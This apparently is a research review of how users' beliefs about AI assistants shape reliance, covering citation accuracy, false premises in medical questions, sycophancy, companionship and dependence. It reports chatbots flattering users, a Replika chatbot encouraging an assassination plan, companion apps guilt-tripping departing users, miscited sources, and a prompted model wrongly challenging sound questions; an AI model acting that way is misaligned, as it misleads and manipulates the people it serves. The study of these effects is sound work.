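| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation or links, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a developer would want.

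The last column, which averages the results for right and wrong answers, depends on Theta being wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would get 77% of the questions right with explanations and links, and 71% with links alone. Removing explanations to make users more careful would then lower their overall accuracy.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For the Brazil question, Theta answered yes but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. This comparison is weaker than the one for links, because only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction and the researchers had not assigned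 the contradictions at random.

People seldom open links, which is an obvious objection to relying on them. In this experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Links also made people more confident even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, links raised their confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although about two-thirds of those answers were still wrong.

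The objection is partly right, but links did improve accuracy. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 20% of the time without links, 24% with links they didn't open, and 37% when they opened at least one. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so the links may not fully explain the 37%. The linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate, yet participants who had opened one still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

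### Health questions

People may check more when the question matters to them. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* (2025), Wardle, Urbani and Wang watched 27 people aged 19 to 80 use Google, ChatGPT and Alexa in 2024. Everyone researched a disputed scientific question, whether the herb St John's wort works for depression, and a question of their own, such as whether to take statins or what was causing their fainting spells.

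No participant reported stopping at Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results. Two-thirds were concerned that ChatGPT didn't cite sources. More than half still used information from AI tools as a lead for further searching, and people were more likely to say they would check elsewhere if the problem was serious. This is good practice, but participants may have been more careful because a researcher was asking them to explain each step and about three-quarters of them had a degree.

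About half of the participants also trusted an answer more when it matched something they had already seen or heard. This check is weaker than it seems when both come from the same source. Amani and colleagues found that assistants tend to cite popular pages, which people are most likely to have read already, so a user may mistake one page and a summary of it for two sources.

Some participants also doubted that the answers were neutral. One had noticed that ChatGPT "really doesn't like disagreeing with people", and another worried that someone with different politics would get a different answer to the same question. Other people may be less wary. Wardle and colleagues cite a survey of 2,002 American adults, a third of whom had used language models for health questions. Respondents saw the models as less biased than search engines.

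### How often the cited page supports the claim

An assistant's citation can fail because the page doesn't exist or because the page doesn't support the claim. A user who clicks the link will notice a missing page at once, but if the page loads and is about the right subject, she has to read it to find out that it doesn't support the claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions that required many sources. A program matched each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page supported the sentence. The table shows four of the models, including the best and worst of the 11 leading commercial ones.

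| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

In one test, raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of citations that supported their sentences from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. A user will probably think a long report with dozens of links is better supported than a short one, which would have been a mistake in this test.

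These figures may be too harsh. The program assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, though it may have applied to only some of them. It also counted unclear cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports an earlier benchmark in which cited pages supported 78% of claims for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. But even at 94%, a reply with 20 citations would contain about one that doesn't support its claim, and a user who thinks of the assistant as a search engine has no reason to expect any.

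### Mistakes in the question

People often type a mistaken belief into a search engine and find out from the results that it is wrong. Suppose a man with bowel cancer believes he will have to wear a colostomy bag for the rest of his life, and searches for advice on living with one. The results may include a page explaining that many patients need a bag only temporarily. If he asks an assistant instead, it may give him the advice without mentioning this, and he will take the omission as confirmation that he needs the bag permanently.

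Linguists say a question has a false presupposition when it takes a false belief for granted. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test of 585 such questions. They collected 994 myths about cancer, used language models to turn them into patients' questions, and kept those that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to correct. Cancer doctors then checked that each question contained a false belief and that the suggested correction was sound.

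The best model, GPT-5, fully corrected the mistake in 42% of the questions, compared with 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all four. The researchers chose questions that models had already failed, so the figures don't show how often an assistant misses a mistake in an ordinary question.

*MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on 100 questions from real patients and found that they were better at spotting mistakes than at not going along with them. GPT-5 pointed out a false assumption in 88% of the questions, but in 73% it gave information that the patient had requested because of one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. GPT-5 must therefore have done both in at least 61% of the questions. Doing both is sometimes right, since the man with bowel cancer may turn out to need a permanent bag. It is dangerous when the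 requested information would be harmful if the assumption is false, because someone skimming may read the instructions and miss the correction.

An assistant is more likely to leave a false claim uncorrected when the user asks for a piece of work instead of an answer. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the claims on their own but 10% inside a task, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99% to 68%. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so the models were partly following instructions. The researchers also wrote up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and some models left the claim uncorrected only after several versions, so a single request would probably produce this failure less often than these figures suggest.

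Telling a model to look out for mistakes can also make it challenge questions that contain none. Zhu and colleagues used an automated method to write a cautionary prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised its score on the cancer myths from 41% to 88%. But on 150 questions that doctors had confirmed contained no false belief, the share it handled correctly fell from 96% to 68%. Most real questions are sound, so if a model wrongly challenged a third of them, users would soon learn to ignore its corrections.

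### Behaviours that become unsafe, and safer ones

Each of the four assumptions makes certain behaviours risky.

| What the user assumes | What becomes unsafe | What is safer |
|---|---|---|
| A source stands behind each sentence | Citing a page that doesn't exist or doesn't support the sentence | Showing the supporting passage with the link, and marking claims that have no source |
| The text is up to date | Giving an old answer with no date | Saying whether the assistant searched, and dating each source |
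| Others would see the same | Tailoring the answer without saying so | Naming the facts about the user that affected the answer |
| The answer is neutral | Merging sources that disagree, or accepting a mistake in the question | Showing the disagreement, and correcting the mistake before answering |

Suppose that the man who planned to leave his job in March asks how many months of savings he needs. The assistant replies, "Experts recommend six months", with a link to a page about emergency funds. The link works and the page is on topic, but it doesn't support the sentence, because it is about people who lose their jobs unexpectedly. He would probably assume that the experts agree and that their advice applies to him. A safer reply, with invented sources, might be:

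> I searched today and found no agreed figure. A government guide to emergency savings (March 2024) suggests "three to six months of expenses", but that advice is for people who lose a job, not people who choose to leave one. A careers adviser (June 2026) recommends "nine months at the least" if you have no job offer. I looked for advice for people who rent, because you mentioned your rent last week.

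He can now see that the lower figure was not meant for someone in his position. Quotations in the reply also partly answer the objection about unopened links, because he can compare each claim with its source without clicking. This works only if the quotations are real. A model can misquote a page just as it can miscite one, so it is safer to have ordinary software copy the passage. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic already offers developers a tool that returns the exact place in a document that supports a citation. None of the experiments described here tested whether quoted passages help people catch errors, so a developer should test this before relying on it.

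Showing disagreement can also mislead. If 20 medical bodies recommend a vaccine and one blogger opposes it, giving each side one sentence would make the question look unsettled. The assistant should say how much support each side has and why they differ, and give a single answer where the evidence clearly favours one.

When the assistant finds no good source, it should say so and still offer what it can. Participants in the study by Degachi and colleagues were disappointed when chatbots sent them to an expert without answering a risky question. One said the chatbot had done "a spectacular job in like not killing me" but hadn't completed the task. Someone who gets no answer may take the question to a less careful source, so the assistant could at least explain what the answer depends on and suggest what to search for.

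## When users treat the assistant as a confidant

Someone who treats an assistant as a confidant believes that it listens, remembers what she has told it, cares how things turn out for her and keeps her secrets. These beliefs are partly true. The assistant processes every word she types, many products store facts from earlier conversations, and her family can't normally see what she wrote. But the company that runs the assistant usually can, and the assistant would not think about her if she stopped writing.

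*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Of that third, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* cites figures showing that 12% of teenagers and over 20% of young adults in the United States turn to chatbots for personal support.

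Confiding makes up a small share of what people type to ChatGPT. In an analysis of 1.1 million conversations, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages (cited in Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*).

### Affirmation that sounds like a friend's opinion

When a close friend says your plan sounds good, she has usually compared it with what she knows about you, and she could have said no. But an assistant's approval may depend mostly on how you worded the question. If you think of the assistant as a friend, you may still act on its approval because you assume it would have warned you about a bad plan.

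*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five experiments on this kind of support, with 3,075 participants. In the first, people wanted much more emotional support and validation from someone close to them than from an AI, but about the same amount of practical information from each. In the second, people discussed a real situation of their own with either an affirming AI or a neutral one that offered several perspectives. They rated the affirming AI higher on certainty and on the emotional support and validation they would normally want from a friend, but no higher on information.

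The third experiment resembles the case of the woman who had meant to talk to her sister about leaving her job. The researchers asked 592 people to name a friend, relative or partner whose advice they would normally seek. After a conversation with the affirming AI, people felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. They also expected that making the other person understand them would take more effort. Both effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations, and the researchers didn't check whether people then skipped talking to the person they had named.

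When 500 people tried affirming, neutral and challenging AIs without labels, 55% chose to continue with the affirming one. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Letting users choose an assistant's manner is therefore unlikely to protect most of them from too much affirmation.

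An assistant's affirmation can be dangerous when a user confides a dangerous plan. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) describes a man whose Replika companion chatbot encouraged him to assassinate Queen Elizabeth. He already wanted to do it before he started using the chatbot, and he took significant steps towards carrying it out. Nobody can say whether he would have gone as far without the encouragement.

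### Seeing a mind and following its advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found no sign that users who think an assistant has feelings are more easily led by it. They asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. When the advice differed from their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

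Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness and guilt. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often. People who rated it as more conscious followed its advice, if anything, slightly less often (a correlation of −0.10). Yet they said they trusted its advice more in general, so here too stated trust did not match reliance.

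The study didn't test personal advice, where Colombatto and colleagues note that an assistant's apparent feelings may matter more than they do for factual questions. A user who asks whether to leave her husband may well care whether her adviser seems to have feelings, whereas a capacity for guilt wouldn't help an adviser know the population of Colombia. The study also included few participants who strongly believed that ChatGPT was conscious (the median rating was 6 out of 100). The researchers measured these beliefs without trying to change them, so the study can't show what would happen if a user came to believe the assistant had a mind.

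A month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues fills part of this gap. They steered one of Meta's Llama models, a method others had used to study sycophancy, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking". The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version about either emotional or political topics for five to ten minutes every weekday.

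Compared with the cold versions, the relationship-seeking ones moved people's view of the AI 14 points out of 100 away from "tool" and towards "friend". They also raised the impression that AI is conscious by 11 points, but raised reliance, a score that included acting on the AI's advice, by less than 3. Discussing emotional matters instead of politics moved people's view of the AI only 6 points towards "friend" but raised reliance by almost 9.

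Reliance in this trial was self-reported, and the score also included wanting to discuss problems with the AI. Even so, the result agrees with Colombatto and colleagues that seeing an assistant as a friend, or as having a mind, does little to make people follow it more. Bringing it their personal problems seems to have a larger effect.

### Feedback loops and mental illness

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, explain how a chatbot and a user could make each other's beliefs more extreme. The name refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Suppose that a man suspects his colleagues of plotting against him:

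1. He tells the chatbot, which tends to agree with users because human raters rewarded agreeable replies during its training.
2. He takes the agreement as outside confirmation from a knowledgeable companion who cares about him, and becomes more certain.
3. His next messages are more suspicious. The chatbot bases its replies on the conversation so far, so its replies become more suspicious too.
4. He grows closer to the chatbot and sees less of the people who might have disagreed.

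Chandra and colleagues kept the chatbot's rate of flattery fixed throughout a conversation in their simulation of delusional spiralling. In the account given here, the user also changes the chatbot.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played both the chatbot and the user, and the researchers instructed the simulated user to be more or less paranoid. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence that the model adapts to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way, but it can't show how a real person would respond. The researchers also told the chatbot to adopt one of six conversational styles, some of which were designed to reinforce paranoia.

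The evidence from real patients is more limited. Two of the researchers report similar patterns among people with emerging psychosis and mania in their British clinics, but such cases can't show whether the chatbot caused the illness, worsened it or only featured in it. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes psychotic symptoms as a rare outcome of intensive use by vulnerable people.

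The risk depends heavily on the user's circumstances. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, so each affirming reply may influence them more. Someone with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject him, and so lose chances to check his beliefs with other people. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human makes people more open to its influence, and they cite the result from Colombatto and colleagues. They also note that the usual safety filters look for overtly harmful text, such as an explicit statement about suicide. A filter that checks one message at a time could pass every message in a conversation that was slowly making someone more paranoid.

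### Dependence and contact with other people

The first large trial of extended chatbot use came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, people were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

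People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for how they had started. People who saw it as a friend were also more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used the chatbot or how they saw it, and people whose social lives were getting worse may simply have turned to it more. The researchers did assign conversation topics. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic did, but less dependent, which suggests that confiding and dependence don't always go together.

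Kirk and colleagues assigned people to more or less companionable versions of an AI. Relationship-seeking versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and increased their interest in AI companionship by about the same amount. These versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People also tired of them, finding them 11 points more engaging than cold versions in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

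Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more in every 11. Attachment was strongest with a moderately relationship-seeking version, close to the manner of a typical model released in 2025. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers over four weeks, so it is at most an early warning, not a diagnosis.

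An affirming assistant may also make users less satisfied with their interactions with other people. In the longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks or were given no AI. Those with the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people, but they came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice. Their sense of being understood by the AI grew over the three weeks even though the researchers wiped its memory after every conversation.

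*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The estimated link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing through reduced contact was tiny, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. The study measured chatbot use and social contact at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

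The role a chatbot plays may affect what kind of trouble users get into. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, sorted the companions into ten roles, and looked for signs of behavioural addiction in the posts. It linked chatbots in the role of romantic partner with using the chatbot to manage one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). It linked coaches and guardians more with disruption to daily life and relationships (25% and 19%). A practical role was therefore not obviously safer than a romantic one. However, people tend to post about unusual experiences, and signs of addiction inferred from posts are much weaker evidence than a clinical interview.

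"Addiction" may be the wrong word. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey that found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 chatbot users, and a label that fits three-quarters of users is unlikely to identify the ones with serious problems. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

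Many companion users also say that their chatbot has helped them. Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users in early 2023, using a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). On average, users rated Replika's effect on their social interactions at 5.2, on their relationships with family and friends at 4.8, and on their self-esteem at 5.6. Those who saw their chatbot as more humanlike reported more benefit. One wrote that time spent caring for their Replika had "probably prevented me from committing suicide twice".

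These were current users, many of them recruited through a Reddit community for Replika fans, so people who had a bad experience and left are probably missing. But the trials don't refute these users' accounts, because they report averages over samples in which most people had others to talk to. A chatbot can't replace conversations that a person wouldn't otherwise have had, and Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this may be why people who didn't use companions expected them to do more harm than users reported.

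### People who use AI mainly for practical tasks

An AI assistant may affect a person's social life even if they see it as a tool. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. Most participants were not looking for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

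Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That is a small effect, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more social support and more contact with people in person. The two groups worked for about the same length of time and didn't differ significantly in mood or general wellbeing. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

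This may be partly because people had to ask one another for help again. Some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, and about 8% of the written comments from the two-week group mentioned turning to people instead of AI. Someone who rings her sister for a recipe will probably talk about other things too. However, 42% of the comments described little or no change.

Participants knew which group they were in, so those in the two-week group may have expected to feel better. They could also earn $80 for staying off AI, compared with less than $6 in the one-day group. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although a separate analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

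The researchers recorded what people used AI for, not what they thought it was. Someone who drafts emails with an assistant all day could still think of it as a friend. But so few of the conversations were personal that confiding is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Even if every user were persuaded that the assistant is only a tool, some of its social effects would probably remain.

### Secrets

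People seem comfortable telling an AI about themselves whether or not it is friendly. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100, while the other signs of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. A relationship-seeking manner added only 2.5 points. Practice discussing emotional topics seems to have mattered more. In the first week, people who discussed these topics were 4 points more comfortable than those who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 9 points. Users who see a privacy notice only when they sign up therefore see it long before they are most willing to disclose.

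Fang and colleagues found that people disclosed more when typing than when speaking, and that the text chatbot "disclosed" about as much as the user did. Trading secrets builds trust between people because both sides take a risk, but a chatbot risks nothing. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes the exchange as one in which the user discloses and the system responds without reciprocity, vulnerability or accountability.

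Therapists usually have a legal duty to keep patients' secrets, but the company behind a general-purpose assistant normally has no equivalent duty. It may store conversations, use them for training or have to produce them in a lawsuit. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. A user who had deleted a conversation about an affair would have had no reason to expect it to be kept for a copyright case.

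The harm depends on the user's circumstances. A woman who complains about her manager through a personal account probably risks little, but her employer may be able to read the complaint if she uses an account it pays for. None of these trials measured whether people thought their conversations were confidential. The closest evidence is the diagrams of ChatGPT that left out OpenAI.

An assistant should never say "this stays between us" or "you can tell me anything". It would be safer for it to mention privacy when a user is about to share something that could hurt her or someone else, such as an admission of a crime or a friend's diagnosis. It could suggest that she leave out names. A warning in every message, though, might put people off asking for help they need.

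### When the model changes or disappears

Someone who treats an assistant as a calculator will see a more accurate model as an improvement, but someone who treats it as a confidant may feel that a stranger has taken a friend's place. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of those users said they had lost a friend. GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, so such distress isn't limited to products sold as companions.

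Guingrich and Graziano recount a similar experience among Replika's users in 2023. Italy imposed sanctions on the app over concerns that children might see erotic content, and the company removed all such content. The change was meant to protect children, but it hurt another vulnerable group, users who had been in romantic relationships with their chatbots. Their chatbots suddenly called the same suggestions gross and distasteful. Many users felt that the chatbot's personality had changed, and some compared the experience to a real breakup.

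Attachment can also form in people who know they are talking to a machine, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out. A user who correctly says that the assistant isn't conscious may still grieve its loss. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, proposes distinguishing an understandable reaction to such a loss from lasting difficulty adapting that disrupts a person's life. Nobody has yet established that these are separate conditions.

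At the end of Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to those two groups. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A company retiring a model should therefore pay attention to how the model handles its last conversations. It could also give users plenty of notice, say what will change and let them keep their conversations, though no trial described here tested those measures.

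### Replies that are too warm or too cold

An assistant's claims to have feelings become unsafe when the user draws conclusions from them. If an assistant says "I was worried about you", the user may assume that it would alert someone if she were in danger. The relationship-seeking models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues made claims like this, but they also joked and asked personal questions, so the trial can't show how much the claims contributed to its results.

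Encouraging users to stay is easier to judge because it has little value to them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye, such as making them feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. These tactics kept people talking for longer. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that some chatbots also appear to need the user, which can leave people feeling obliged to return and look after them.

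A good friend sometimes takes sides, but an assistant has usually heard only one side. If it tells a user "Your manager is toxic and you deserve better", it sounds as if it knows both people. "From what you describe, that was unfair. What would he say happened?" still supports the user, but makes clear that the judgement is based on her account.

An assistant can also do harm by being cold. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the neutral voice, which the researchers instructed to be more professional, failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages, compared with 8% for the expressive voice. The neutral voice's heaviest users socialised less and had more problematic use than people who spent as long with the text version. Part of this difference may come from the use of voice rather than from coldness.

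Coldness probably matters most when a user has just disclosed something painful. Suppose that a woman writes after midnight that she can't see the point in going on, and that the assistant is the only one she can talk to. A reply that is too warm might be:

> I'm so glad you came to me. I love our talks and I'll always be here for you. You don't need people who can't understand you.

This makes promises that the assistant can't keep and encourages her to withdraw from the people who could help. A reply that is too cold might be:

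> I can't help with this. Please call 988.

The number is right, as 988 is the US crisis line. But she has just confided in what she sees as a friend, and the friend has ended the conversation. She may not call, and may say less next time. A safer reply gives her the number and keeps talking:

> That sounds very hard to carry alone, and it was right to tell someone. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you might act on it, please call or text 988 now. Someone will answer at any hour. I'm an AI, so I can't come over or check on you later. Could anyone be with you tonight? You've mentioned your sister, and I can help you write to her.

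This reply is kind without claiming to feel anything, and it corrects the belief that could hurt her most, which is that the assistant can look after her. None of the trials described here compared replies like these, so a developer should have clinicians review the wording.

Most people who confide in an assistant are not in crisis. Someone who wants to grumble about a bad day doesn't need a crisis line, and an assistant that told them to call a friend every time would soon seem as cold as one that refused to talk.

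## Correcting what users believe about the assistant

A correction makes a user safer only if she believes it and acts differently. Researchers have changed what people believe about AI with a few sentences or a five-minute video. They have had less success changing what people do, and one attempt to teach people more about an assistant may have made them less careful.

### Early experiments on framing

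In the trip-planning experiment by Khadpe and colleagues, the descriptions of the agent varied in warmth as well as competence, and the two had opposite effects. People who were told the agent was competent seemed to compare it with that description and judge that it fell short. Those who were told it was warm found the warmth they expected, rated the agent more highly, talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it. Experience may therefore correct an inflated idea of an assistant's competence more easily than a false idea that it cares.

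Khadpe and colleagues also found a reason a company might not want to correct either idea. People who had not yet used a system were more drawn to one whose description suggested high competence and warmth. A company that described its product honestly could lose customers before they tried it, even if those who did try it ended up happier.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, told people before a conversation that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Everyone talked to the same AI, which MIT News describes as an agent for mental health support. People who perceived a caring motive found the AI more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. This result compares people by the motive they perceived rather than by what they were told, so some of the difference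 may come from who was ready to believe the statement.

Warnings don't always work, either. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers told people to expect poor performance from an AI system that was actually fake. People still performed better and responded faster when they thought they had its help.

### Three videos about language models

Chen and colleagues' videos each lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. They differed in one segment. The machine video explained how a language model generates text, the tool video explained what tasks it suits, and the companion video explained how it could be a social partner with intentions of its own. In November 2024, viewers and a group who had watched no video rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to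 7.

People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things (5.00 against 4.47), and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for physiological ones. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers drew some conclusions of their own.

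The machine and tool videos are closer to what a developer would use as a correction, and they did not detectably lower the ratings, possibly because the average for emotional capacities was already near the bottom of the scale. We can't tell from the experiment how the machine video would affect someone who firmly believes that her assistant loves her. Taken together, the three videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for people who had watched nothing). A correction might therefore leave a user more certain of what she already believed.

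However, tool viewers trusted the models' outputs most, at 4.77 out of 7, and companion viewers trusted them least, at 4.31. Telling a user that the assistant is "only a tool" may make her less likely to see it as a friend, but it is a poor way to make her doubt its factual claims.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues tested whether the videos also changed behaviour. They recruited 604 new people and showed videos to all but about a quarter of them, who again watched nothing. Everyone got eight factual questions with answers from "Theta", the invented AI that Kim and colleagues had used. Four of the answers were wrong, and two of the wrong answers and two of the right ones had explanations that contradicted themselves.

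The companion video again raised people's ratings of the models' mental capacities. But people in every group gave the same answer as Theta about equally often, from 74% of the time for tool viewers to 77% for companion viewers, with no significant differences.

The machine video's one effect on behaviour was that its viewers followed fewer contradictory answers. They followed 57% of them, compared with 62% across all four groups, which implies about 64% in the other three. Each person saw four such answers, so this amounts to about one fewer contradictory answer followed for every four viewers. They followed consistent answers about as often as everyone else (87%, against 85% overall). That is promising, because a good correction should make people doubt suspicious answers without making them doubt everything. But following fewer contradictory answers would not necessarily have made them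 more accurate, because half of those answers gave the right verdict. Viewers would also have had no contradiction to notice when a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation.

Using Theta also affected what some people believed. Companion viewers who rated the models before answering the questions gave cognitive capacities 5.83, while those who answered the questions first gave them 5.41. For tool viewers, the ratings were 5.33 and 4.79. These comparisons were exploratory, and the difference was not significant across all the groups combined. They suggest that seeing an assistant fail can correct a user's idea of it, but few assistants fail as often or as visibly as Theta did.

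Chen and colleagues measured the effects within minutes of participants watching a single video, using trivia with nothing at stake. Their results don't show what happens after a month, or when a user is deciding whether to leave her job.

### Teaching people how the assistant works

The cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues tested a fuller explanation. Its 48 participants knew little about AI writing assistants and had 20 minutes to write a letter of about 300 words. When they pressed Tab, the assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake.

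Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the underlying language model generated suggestions and how the system filtered them. The table compares the two groups. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of video had no effect.

| | Taught how to use it | Also taught how it works | *p* |
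|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test about the assistant (out of 7) | 5.2 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| Acceptance ratio (suggestions accepted per request) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Editing of accepted suggestions (characters deleted soon after accepting) | 17% | 18% | 0.87 |
| Share of the letter the participant typed | 61% | 58% | 0.31 |
| Rating for ease of use (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
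| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 15% | 23% | 0.08 |

The extra explanation improved people's understanding but didn't detectably change how they controlled the assistant. They asked for, accepted and edited suggestions about as often as the other group. But their finished letters had more errors, by two-thirds of a standard deviation. Researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

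Participants in both groups noticed that the suggestions contained mistakes, and both groups picked faulty suggestions less often than the 40% expected from choosing at random. So the people who had learned how the assistant worked were still choosing, but less carefully than the other group. One of them said in an interview that she could use the suggestions or "dismiss them if they are bad". They may have been less careful because they trusted the assistant too much. Rismani and colleagues also suggest that they may have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling.

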